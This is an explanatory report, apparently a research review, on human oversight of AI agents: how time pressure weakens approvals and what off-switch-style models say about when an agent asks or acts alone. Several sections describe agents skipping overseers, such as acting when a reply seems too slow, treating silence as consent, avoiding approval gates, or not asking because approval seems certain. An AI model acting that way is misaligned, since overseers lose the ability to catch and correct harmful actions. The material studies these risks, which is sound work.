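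Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on advice. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. They agreed with flawed advice 51% of the time without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants seem to have kept hurrying after the clock disappeared, which narrowed the difference. If that also happens outside the laboratory, an overseer could keep making hasty decisions for some time after an emergency, though these sessions lasted only 20 minutes.

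The effect of time pressure also depends on when the advice arrives. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the aid's advice came before people looked at the image, time pressure hurt performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after they had looked, time pressure hurt only the people working without an aid. Swaroop and colleagues likewise found that agreement with flawed advice rose less, from 36% to 44%, when people had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. They also report that in experiments by Cao and colleagues, giving people less time to reconsider an answer after seeing the advice usually lowered their reliance on it.

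One explanation that fits these results is that hurried people keep the answer they already have, whether it is the machine's or one they committed to before seeing the machine's. An approval request normally puts the machine's answer first, because the agent has already picked an action. If so, time pressure should make overseers more likely to approve. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested people who were approving an agent's actions.

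People also inspect less when they are hurried. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) used a simulated medical image that people uncovered with a mouse, which recorded how much of it they inspected. A highly reliable aid removed the harm from time pressure, but people searched less both when they were hurried and when they had the aid. The person and the aid together always did worse than the aid alone.

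In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to check each bag, and an aid that was right 85% of the time. People with 5 seconds were worse at detecting weapons, and the aid made performance slightly worse overall. A bag counted as safe if nobody answered in time, so the task worked like a veto arrangement.

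Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, studied a decision similar to the one made at passport control. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system and could change their own. Participants knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most when they had seen the photographs for only 2 seconds, but in all three conditions accuracy fell when the system was wrong. The system was wrong on only two of the 26 pairs in each condition, so the experiment is a weak test of whether time pressure makes people accept more errors. The photographs had also disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants could not check them again.

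### Bigger errors, and the limits of extra time

Many overseers have to judge quantities rather than answer yes or no, and time pressure can make their errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

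The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. It also led some experts to abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one, at a rate of about 7%. The time limit didn't raise that rate, but when experts made this error under time pressure, their final estimates were further from the truth.

The study also measured *anchoring*, the tendency of an early piece of information to pull later judgments toward it. If an expert's own estimate is I and the AI's is A, the final estimate F can be written as

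F = (1 − w)I + wA,

where w is the weight given to the AI. An expert who would have said 40% but sees the AI say 60% ends up at 50% if w is one half. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more when time was limited. More experienced experts relied on it less.

Giving people more time is only a partial remedy. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of an AI's advice, both wrong and correct. They chose how long to think and may have spent longer on cases they already doubted, so we can't infer from this what a longer time limit would do. Higher stakes also made people deliberate longer, but they tended to follow wrong advice more often. Some people apparently use the extra time to persuade themselves to agree with the AI, or feel safer sharing a serious decision with it.

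Individual habits may matter as much as time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues split their volunteers by how often they followed flawed advice. The half who followed it less scored better than the AI alone, even under time pressure, while the other half generally did not. On hard questions under time pressure, people in the more trusting half scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that asking for the overseer's own judgment first could help overseers who are most prone to following bad advice.

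### Military experiments and the Patriot incidents

In the best-known military experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from a few features, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

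People changed their answer in 23% of cases. Those with a little background in AI switched most often after AI advice, about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Switching was about three percentage points more common in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and they always came second, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the time limit alone.

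Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The analysis used the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials in these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

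Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower error rate. That's plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, and they took the test three years later. The difference in error rates remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores. However, a classroom survey with bonus points is very different from operating a battery under missile attack.

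*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to real military planning. Sixteen people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes per scenario to assign missiles to missions. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The reversal doubled the odds that people would call up a computer-generated plan but didn't significantly change their performance. Several said afterward that they should have used the automation but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The person with the best score in the hurried scenario accepted the computer's plan as good enough, then made one small change.

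The 2003 Patriot incidents are the usual real-world example of too much trust in automation. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error by the automated system and continued because units were used to relying on its automatic settings. In the F-18 case, once the tactical director had ordered the launchers to ready, only aborting the missile in flight could have saved the aircraft.

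It is hard to say how much a longer decision time would have helped. With another minute to look at the false missile track, the director might still have misunderstood what the order would do. In the Tornado case, the system's misidentification and the crews' habits also contributed. The incidents are good evidence that automation errors can kill people when operators are used to trusting the system, but they don't show how much was due to time pressure rather than training and design.

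Crews under pressure can also trust the machine too little. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

### Reports from Gaza and Iran

The most widely repeated figure about hurried approval, 20 seconds, comes from an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The report is about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants. According to the report, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target Lavender had suggested before approving a strike. Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

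The Israeli army disputes this. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, the Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that its systems aid human analysis and don't replace it, and it called the report's figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that officers had only seconds was "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

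The system's existence is established, but the 20-second approvals are an allegation by anonymous sources, which the army denies. People often lose track of this distinction. The Cove's article calls the figure disputed, but a few paragraphs later treats the reported 20-second approvals as an example of "cognitive failure".

Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, its significance depends on how closely people had examined the target beforehand. Those 20 seconds might be the final confirmation of a target that analysts had studied for days, or the only human attention the target ever got. The Cove's article describes a scenario of the first kind, in which an allied team has watched a target for 16 hours and the commander has 90 seconds to authorize the strike. The commander has never met the team and can't fully audit the AI recommendation, so the team's work helps only to the extent that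 the commander can trust it.

The argument resumed in 2026 with the US war against Iran. Relying on press reports, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days by using the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that combines data from many sensors. Before the war, 20 people in an Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

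The public reports don't give the number of officers who approved attacks or how long they spent on each decision. The reported 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours average one every 86 seconds. One officer approving them all would have had almost no time for judgment, but 50 officers working in parallel could have spent more than an hour on each. Faster data collection could also, in principle, leave officers more time to think.

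Critics worry that in practice militaries use the time saved to strike more targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a hearing in Congress on September 16, where witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene. The laboratory evidence makes this a reasonable concern, but nobody has published measurements of how accurately officers in the Iran campaign judged AI recommendations, or how their accuracy changed with the time they had.

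### What a hurried approval is worth as training data

For an agent that learns from its overseer's decisions, the main problem with a hurried approval is that it is weaker evidence that the action was right. In an invented example, 90% of an agent's proposed actions are right. A careful overseer and a hurried one both approve 95% of the right actions, but the careful one approves 20% of the wrong ones and the hurried one approves 80%.

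| | Careful overseer | Hurried overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved actions that are right | 98% | 91% |
| Refused actions that are wrong | 64% | 31% |
| Average reward for a right action | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average reward for a wrong action | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An action has a 90% chance of being right before the hurried overseer decides, and approval raises this only to 91%. Refusals also become less informative, because most of the actions the overseer now refuses are fine.

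The last two rows assume that training gives a reward of 1 for each approval and 0 for each refusal. The gap in average reward between right and wrong actions is 0.75 with the careful overseer but only 0.15 with the hurried one, so the hurried overseer gives the agent a much weaker reason to prefer right actions. Measuring the smaller gap with the same relative precision would take about 25 times as many decisions, because the number needed grows with the square of the ratio between the gaps.

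More data can make up for hurried decisions only if the overseer's mistakes are random. If people in a hurry consistently approve bad actions that look right at a glance, an agent trained on more of their decisions will learn the same mistake more firmly. Fatigue from answering many requests could also make decisions less reliable, even when the overseer has plenty of time for each one.

Anchoring also distorts the feedback, though more subtly, by mixing in the agent's own opinion. In the pathology example, the expert would have said 40% but settled on 50% after seeing the AI's 60%. If developers then train the AI on the expert's final answer, its error appears to be 10 points instead of 20. The more the expert relies on the AI, the smaller its errors appear, and when w equals 1 they don't appear in the data at all.

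In a log that records only "approved" or "refused", a five-second glance looks the same as a ten-minute review. Recording how long the overseer had the request open would help to tell them apart, although some of the longest times will come from overseers who left the request open while they were away.

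## When waiting has a cost: how agents decide whether to ask

A hurried approval gives an agent weak evidence about whether its action was right, and a slow one can affect whether the agent asks at all. Many agents have some choice about asking. A coding agent may judge which steps need a person's input, and an agent that can work around a permission check has much the same choice. Asking helps these agents make better decisions but takes time.

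Most of the theory concerns *optimal* behavior, meaning what an agent would do if it knew all the probabilities and costs and calculated correctly. Trained agents may not behave that way.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a very simple version of the choice. A robot aims to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure how much a possible action is worth to that human. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

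Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The human knows which is the case, and so allows the action only when it is good. The average values are:

- acting now: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- asking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The difference of 3 is the harm that the human would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human decides rationally, asking is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by asking, and does worse by asking if the human might make a mistake.

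The robot benefits from asking only because the human's answer depends on whether the action is good. If the human approved at random half the time, asking would be worth 2, and the robot would do better to act without asking. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

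Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with the action's value, E[π′] is its average, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the human more discerning. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

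Designers can't simply make a robot extremely uncertain so that it always asks. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was less useful to its owner, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Adding a clock

In the off-switch game the human answers at once and waiting is free. Now suppose that the answer takes t seconds, and that the agent's discount factor is 0.99 per second. Asking is then worth 7 × 0.99ᵗ. The agent should ask only if this is more than the 4 it gets by acting now, which means

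t < ln(4/7) / ln(0.99) ≈ 56 seconds.

An agent that expects the answer in 40 seconds will ask, and one that expects it in 90 seconds will act alone. Neither is less concerned about the human's interests than the other. The limit depends on the details of the example:

| Change to the example | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 56 seconds |
| Discount factor of 0.999 per second | 9 minutes |
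| No discounting | No limit |
| Action is good with probability 0.9 | 12 seconds |
| A bad action costs 20 instead of 10 | 194 seconds |
| Overseer approves 95% of good actions and 20% of bad ones | 41 seconds |
| Overseer approves 95% of good actions and 80% of bad ones | 6 seconds |

The last two rows use the careful and hurried overseers from the earlier example about training data. The hurried overseer prevents so little harm that even a short wait outweighs the benefit of asking. Overseers with long queues are likely to be both slow to reply and hurried when they do, so the two problems can compound.

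Raising the stakes doesn't necessarily make the agent wait longer. If both outcomes are a thousand times larger, the limit is still 56 seconds, because discounting shrinks large and small values by the same proportion. With a fixed penalty of 0.05 points per second instead, the agent would wait up to 60 seconds in the original example and a thousand times longer in the larger one.

Discounting also matters only if the agent already expects the action to be good on average. If good and bad outcomes are equally likely and equal in size, acting is worth 0, and even a heavily discounted answer is worth more.

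These limits apply to an agent that can act without permission. A strictly enforced approval gate prevents that, but discounting still lowers the value of any plan that includes a request, so the agent may prefer a worse plan that never reaches the gate. This follows from the model, not from observations of real agents. An agent in a veto arrangement makes a related calculation about whether to finish within the veto window.

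### Delays in the world and delays in the formula

Without discounting, the limit disappears because a correct answer is worth 7 whenever it arrives. This is reasonable for some tasks but wrong when the delay changes the outcome. For example, if a supplier's offer expires at noon, an agent that gets approval at one o'clock can no longer accept it.

An agent can account for such deadlines without discounting. Suppose the offer expires in five minutes. If the answer will arrive before then, asking is worth 7, so the agent should ask. Otherwise asking is worth 0, and the agent should act without asking.

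Other delays affect only the calculated reward. Suppose an agent plans to reorganize a folder overnight and nobody will open it until morning, so waiting an hour for permission does no harm. But a discount factor of 0.99 per second reduces a reward that arrives an hour later to practically nothing, so the agent acts without asking. The designer may not have intended this, because discount factors below 1 are often used partly to keep the sum of rewards finite in tasks with no fixed end.

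Designers can check whether the people affected would mind if the same work finished later. If they wouldn't, the delay matters only in the formula, and the designer can remove its effect, for example by not counting the time while a request is pending. If they would mind, changing the formula would only hide the problem, and the overseer would need to answer faster or give permission in advance.

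*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, an early office system in which each member of a research group had a software assistant called Friday. Among other tasks, Friday decided whether its user would make it to a meeting on time, and it could ask the user through a Palm VII handheld. If the user didn't reply, the delay could leave colleagues waiting in a meeting room, but it didn't harm Friday or its user.

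### When the overseer may not answer

An agent often doesn't know how long an answer will take. Suppose that in the earlier example the overseer answers after 20 seconds with probability 0.8 and otherwise is away for an hour. The average wait is more than 12 minutes, far beyond the 56-second limit. Asking is still worthwhile if the agent can stop waiting. It asks, waits 20 seconds, and acts alone if it has heard nothing. This plan is worth

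(0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4) × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 5.2,

compared with 4 for acting immediately. So average latency can be a poor guide to whether an agent should ask.

But the plan also changes the default, because the overseer effectively has 20 seconds to object before the agent treats silence as consent. An overseer who expected the agent to wait for approval could return to find the action done.

Scerri and colleagues studied longer plans of this kind and found that a rigid choice between deciding alone and handing the decision over could fail badly when the person in charge didn't respond. Their agents could hand a decision to the user, take it back, or postpone the deadline, for instance by telling the other participants that a meeting would start late. Postponing gives the agent an alternative to waiting or acting, and it often suits cases where a delay does some harm but is tolerable.

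The agents calculated their plans from estimated costs and probabilities. As the cost of transferring control rose, they made more decisions alone. They also decided alone more often when the cost of postponement was very low or very high than when it was moderate. The researchers ran the system around the clock for months, and it made thousands of decisions about when to consult someone. Users sometimes wanted a guarantee that the agents would leave a particular decision to them, so the researchers added constraints that the cost calculation could not override.

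### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions in which both sides can learn. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action. The agent chooses *play*, which carries out the action, or *ask*, which defers to the human. The human simultaneously chooses *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only when the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

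The agent decides whether the human has any say, so this setup is neither an approval gate nor a veto arrangement. Overman and Bayati chose it to study what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily.

Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation. Under two assumptions, if the switch doesn't lower the agent's expected total reward, it doesn't lower the human's either. An agent that learns to ask less because doing so benefits it would then not harm the human.

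The game must be a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, a single function Φ, called the potential, captures whatever each player gains or loses by changing its own policy:

- agent's value = Φ + a term that the agent's policy can't affect
- human's value = Φ + a term that the human's policy can't affect

The game must also satisfy the *ask-burden assumption*, which requires that the human's extra term doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Roughly, answering questions may burden the human but must not give the human any benefit that Φ leaves out.

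If the agent doesn't lose by playing, Φ can't have fallen, because the agent's extra term hasn't changed. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in the human's extra term. Neither change is negative, so the human doesn't lose.

The second assumption fails when waiting lowers only the agent's reward. Suppose that in the earlier example waiting takes 3.5 points from the agent and none from the human. Asking is then worth 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 to the agent and acting is worth 4, so the agent acts. The human's value drops from 7 to 4. In the theorem's terms, Φ rises from 3.5 to 4, but the human's extra term falls from 3.5 to 0. So the guarantee can fail exactly when a delay lowers the agent's reward but doesn't matter to the human.

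Giving both players the same reward, including the same penalty for each question, satisfies both assumptions. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem is then straightforward, since anything that raises one player's reward raises the other's. The hard part is writing a shared reward that reflects what the human wants, which includes specifying unsafe actions in advance. They also proved a weaker result for players whose rewards differ. If each player's reward contains a private part of at most κ per step, the human's loss from the switch is at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 400κ, so even a small private penalty for waiting can leave the human with little protection.

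Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one to act as the agent and the other as the human. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user wants to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't specify when the access should end. The researchers trained the models on 114 scenarios and tested them on 30 others. The scoring deducted 3 points for each question and another 3 for each act of oversight, while acting alone at a risky step usually brought a penalty of 18 to 50 points.

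After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model in the human role oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. Because these policies were learned, this is fairly direct evidence that training with a penalty for asking can teach an agent to ask selectively. Early in training, the agent already asked at about 85% of risky steps, probably because its instructions were to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky. Its behavior changed more at safe steps, where asking fell from 40–50% to under 10% on average.

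The experiment provides little evidence about slow answers, because the charge was the same however long an answer might take, and the expected penalty at a risky step was usually well above the 6 points for asking and overseeing. Making the charge grow with the wait would show when the agent stops asking at risky steps. Overman and Bayati also note that testing with real people still needs to be done.

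**When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't.** An optimal agent can also stop asking because it expects the overseer to approve anyway. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), which extends the Oversight Game, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is failing. The robot's planned grasp has an expected loss of 840. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is only a 30% chance of a hazard. By the operator's estimate, the grasp is worth +49 on average, so the operator would approve it if asked. The robot anticipates this, goes ahead without asking, and topples the stack.

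If the operator treated the question itself as a warning, asking would be worthwhile in this example as long as the deduction for asking was less than 420 points. Tong sets it at 100. A long wait could push the deduction past 420, as could an overseer who has come to treat questions as routine. Tong's results are theoretical and don't involve trained agents.

### Several agents sharing one person

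Many people now supervise several agents at once, so one agent's question can delay another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation with agents that need information rather than permission. In its main example, each agent handles one purchase for a manager but doesn't know some requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The agent can search old records, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The manager is available only in some periods and can answer one question per period.

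One might expect an agent with other work to put off asking, since it has something useful to do. Wang and colleagues proved that the optimal agent sometimes does the opposite. In their numerical example, each period of delay, each question and each answer costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The manager is available half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the records contain the requirement, in which case a single search finds it. The expected total costs work out as follows:

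| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching. An agent with other work has to postpone it to search, but can keep working while the manager answers. So it asks first, and searches only if the manager is away. The chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

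The agent can withdraw its question if a search succeeds, which makes asking early more attractive. Wang and colleagues conclude that asking few questions is an unreliable sign of good design. An agent that makes better use of the manager's time could ask more questions and so look worse by that measure.

A slower manager gives an agent more reason to search. When only the missing requirement holds up a task and the agent has already asked, it should keep searching while the manager is away if

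q(η + w/a) > c,

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η the cost of an answer, w the cost of one period's delay, a the chance that the manager is available in a period, and c the cost of a search. With the costs above and a manager who is available half the time, a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. If the manager is available one period in ten, 0.9% is enough.

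Which question the manager should answer first depends on all the tasks. In one example, purchase A is urgent but its requirement is probably in the records, while purchase B is less urgent and its requirement probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer the question about A first. If a third agent has a question that only the manager can answer, the manager should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records and leave the manager free for the third agent.

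Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues built an approximation that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the optimum. Its average cost was also 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. It was only about 1% lower than that of a policy that let each agent ignore the others in these small cases, but 12% lower in simulations with 48 tasks.

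They also had language-model agents carry out procurement tasks under each policy. When the human was rarely available and searching was expensive, the coordinated agents asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks instead of 4.0, and costs were 11% lower on average across ten sets, though this varied widely between sets. The human was a script that always gave the correct answer, and the language models didn't decide when to ask. The study therefore examines optimal and near-optimal policies and provides no evidence about what agents learn.

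In this model, an agent can't guess the missing requirement and proceed. As with an approval gate, a slow human delays the task, but the agent never bypasses them.

### When an answer still helps

Agents outside such a model often do guess, and work based on a wrong guess can make a later answer less useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by removing a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplying it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The study compared these runs with runs in which the agent had the information from the start or never received it.

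The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-use tasks. The numbers give the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| An input, such as a data source | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

An answer about the goal was almost as good 10% of the way through as at the start, but lost most of its value by 30%. An answer about an input helped a little until about the halfway point. By 90%, agents that received the input did worse than agents that never got it.

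Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern by how much of the completed work depends on the missing fact. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on it, then

value of an answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

Almost every action depends on the goal, but only some depend on a particular input.

The 10% figure is not a general rule. MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. On a benchmark of software repairs, an answer about the goal still helped when it came 90% of the way through the task, raising the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. On a third benchmark, of office tasks, success rates were low and the timing of answers about the goal had no reliable effect.

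Time in this study means progress through the task. If an agent stops work when it asks, a ten-minute answer arrives at the same point in the task as a ten-second one. If the agent continues, a slower answer means it does more work based on an assumption that may be wrong. Continuing is safe when the work doesn't depend on the answer, as in Wang and colleagues' model, but an agent may misjudge which work that is.

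Gulati and colleagues also observed when existing models asked questions unprompted. Each of three models worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information and could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is late for a question about the goal. Although GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Claude, it succeeded in fewer, 3% compared with 11%.

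These percentages describe the observed behavior of three finished models that newer ones have since replaced. The simulated user was equally available to all three, so slow answers during the sessions can't explain the differences. The models' training may explain them, but the study didn't examine it.

### What training teaches agents about asking

The 56-second limit assumes that the agent knows its chances and weighs them correctly. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether language models learn to do this when each check reduces the final reward. In their question-answering task, a model could answer from memory or first look the answer up. Looking up multiplied the reward by γ, so the optimal rule was to look up when

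γ × accuracy after looking up ≥ accuracy from memory.

This rule has the same form as the one for asking an overseer. If looking something up raises accuracy from 30% to 60%, it is worthwhile as long as γ is at least 0.5. Without training, the model adjusted only weakly to the penalty for looking things up.

In a second task, a model trained with reinforcement learning had to read a data file of unknown format. It could test the format first or try some code right away. The relative costs of the two options varied, so trying the code first was sometimes the better choice. Training raised the model's average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but it also taught the model to test first every time, whatever the costs.

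When Ding and colleagues trained the model with estimates of the likely file formats, it adapted to the costs and earned 0.268. The model could apparently weigh costs against uncertainty but hadn't learned to estimate the uncertainty. The checks went to a computer, not a person, so the result applies to human overseers only by analogy. It suggests that an agent trained with discounting might not learn a precise time limit for asking, and might check too often, as this one did, or too rarely.

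Rewarding an agent directly for asking questions has a larger effect. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model to answer financial questions, some of which were ambiguous. After supervised training on example conversations, the model never asked for clarification. They then used reinforcement learning, with a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The model then asked about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones, and its answers became more accurate.

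Asking for clarification on 26% of clear questions can still mean many unnecessary interruptions, because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset were ambiguous. If the test questions had the same mix, roughly six in ten of the model's requests for clarification would have been about clear questions. Li and colleagues used another language model as the user and didn't penalize requests for the time spent waiting for a reply. If a real person were answering a queue of requests, the unnecessary ones would delay replies to the others.

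## What agents learn from corrections that arrive late

A slow overseer can affect learning even when the agent never waits for permission. In many training setups, the agent keeps acting while a person watches and signals approval or disapproval, or takes over the controls. By the time the person reacts, the agent has often taken other actions, so the training method has to work out which earlier action the correction was about. This is a form of *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which actions were responsible for an outcome.

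Suppose a robot takes ten actions a second and its overseer needs 0.8 seconds to react. The robot turns toward the edge of a table, and the overseer presses a "bad" button. The signal arrives eight actions late, when the robot may already be turning back. If so, training that applies the signal to the latest action penalizes turning back instead of turning toward the edge.

An approval gate avoids this problem because each answer belongs to a particular request. Even a refusal that comes an hour later can be matched to the refused action, as long as the log links the two. A long approval latency can therefore delay a job without confusing the training, but a reaction time of less than a second can confuse it even when the job isn't delayed.

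### Spreading feedback over earlier actions

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a training method that allows for human reaction time. A person watches the agent and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad. From these signals, the agent learns to predict the feedback the person would give each action in each situation, and it picks the action with the best predicted feedback. It ignores the feedback that later actions might receive, which a UT Austin summary describes as using a discount factor of 0.

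When actions come too quickly for a person to judge one at a time, TAMER divides each signal among several recent actions. The designer first chooses a probability distribution f for the person's reaction time. If an action started tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ.

Each recent action's share of the credit is the probability, under the designer's assumption, that the person was reacting to that action. The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone gave no credit to the last 0.2 seconds because they assumed that people can't react that fast. The agent then compares the signal with its prediction for the weighted mix of recent actions and adjusts its model to reduce the difference.

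The designers tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car took an action about every 0.15 seconds, and the designers assumed that all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

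The same setting would fail for the robot near the table edge, because the bad turn happened 0.8 seconds before the signal and would get no credit. A wider range would include the turn but weaken the lesson. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which extended the method to more complex tasks such as a bowling game, tried a range of 0.28 to 4 seconds. With that range, the robot's bad turn would get less than 3% of the credit. Repeated feedback could make up for some of this, because the bad turn would be included each time while the actions around it would vary.

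Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, which on average did better in total over 20 attempts than two reinforcement learning agents that learned from the task's own reward. The experiment shows that people can train a fast-acting agent this way, but not how much the credit formula helped, because Knox and Stone didn't test a version that ignored reaction time.

### Decision processes with a constant delay

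Reinforcement learning theory has a more general way to handle delay. The theory normally assumes the *Markov property*, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting what happens next. A delay breaks this assumption. If the robot's camera image is 0.8 seconds old, what happens next also depends on the eight actions the robot has chosen since the image was taken.

Adding those actions to the state solves the problem. For a constant delay of Δ steps, the *augmented state* is

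xₜ = (sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, …, aₜ₋₁),

where sₜ₋Δ is the last state the agent has observed and the other terms are the actions it has chosen since then. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this turns the delayed problem back into an ordinary decision process, and that the same construction works when actions take effect late. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) adds that the best policy for the new process is also the best policy for the delayed one.

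The drawback is the large number of augmented states. If the robot has four possible actions, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible sequences of eight actions, and each observed state needs one augmented state for each sequence.

A late correction fits the same scheme if the agent also remembers the situation it refers to. If the delay were always 0.8 seconds, training could match each signal to the action eight steps earlier, but people's reaction times vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) handles varying delays by storing enough actions to cover the longest delay and adding the actual delay to the state. That works for a computer network that timestamps its messages, but a button press doesn't record when the person noticed the mistake. People may also wait on purpose to see whether the agent recovers, so the delay can depend on the agent's behavior.

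### When the overseer takes over late

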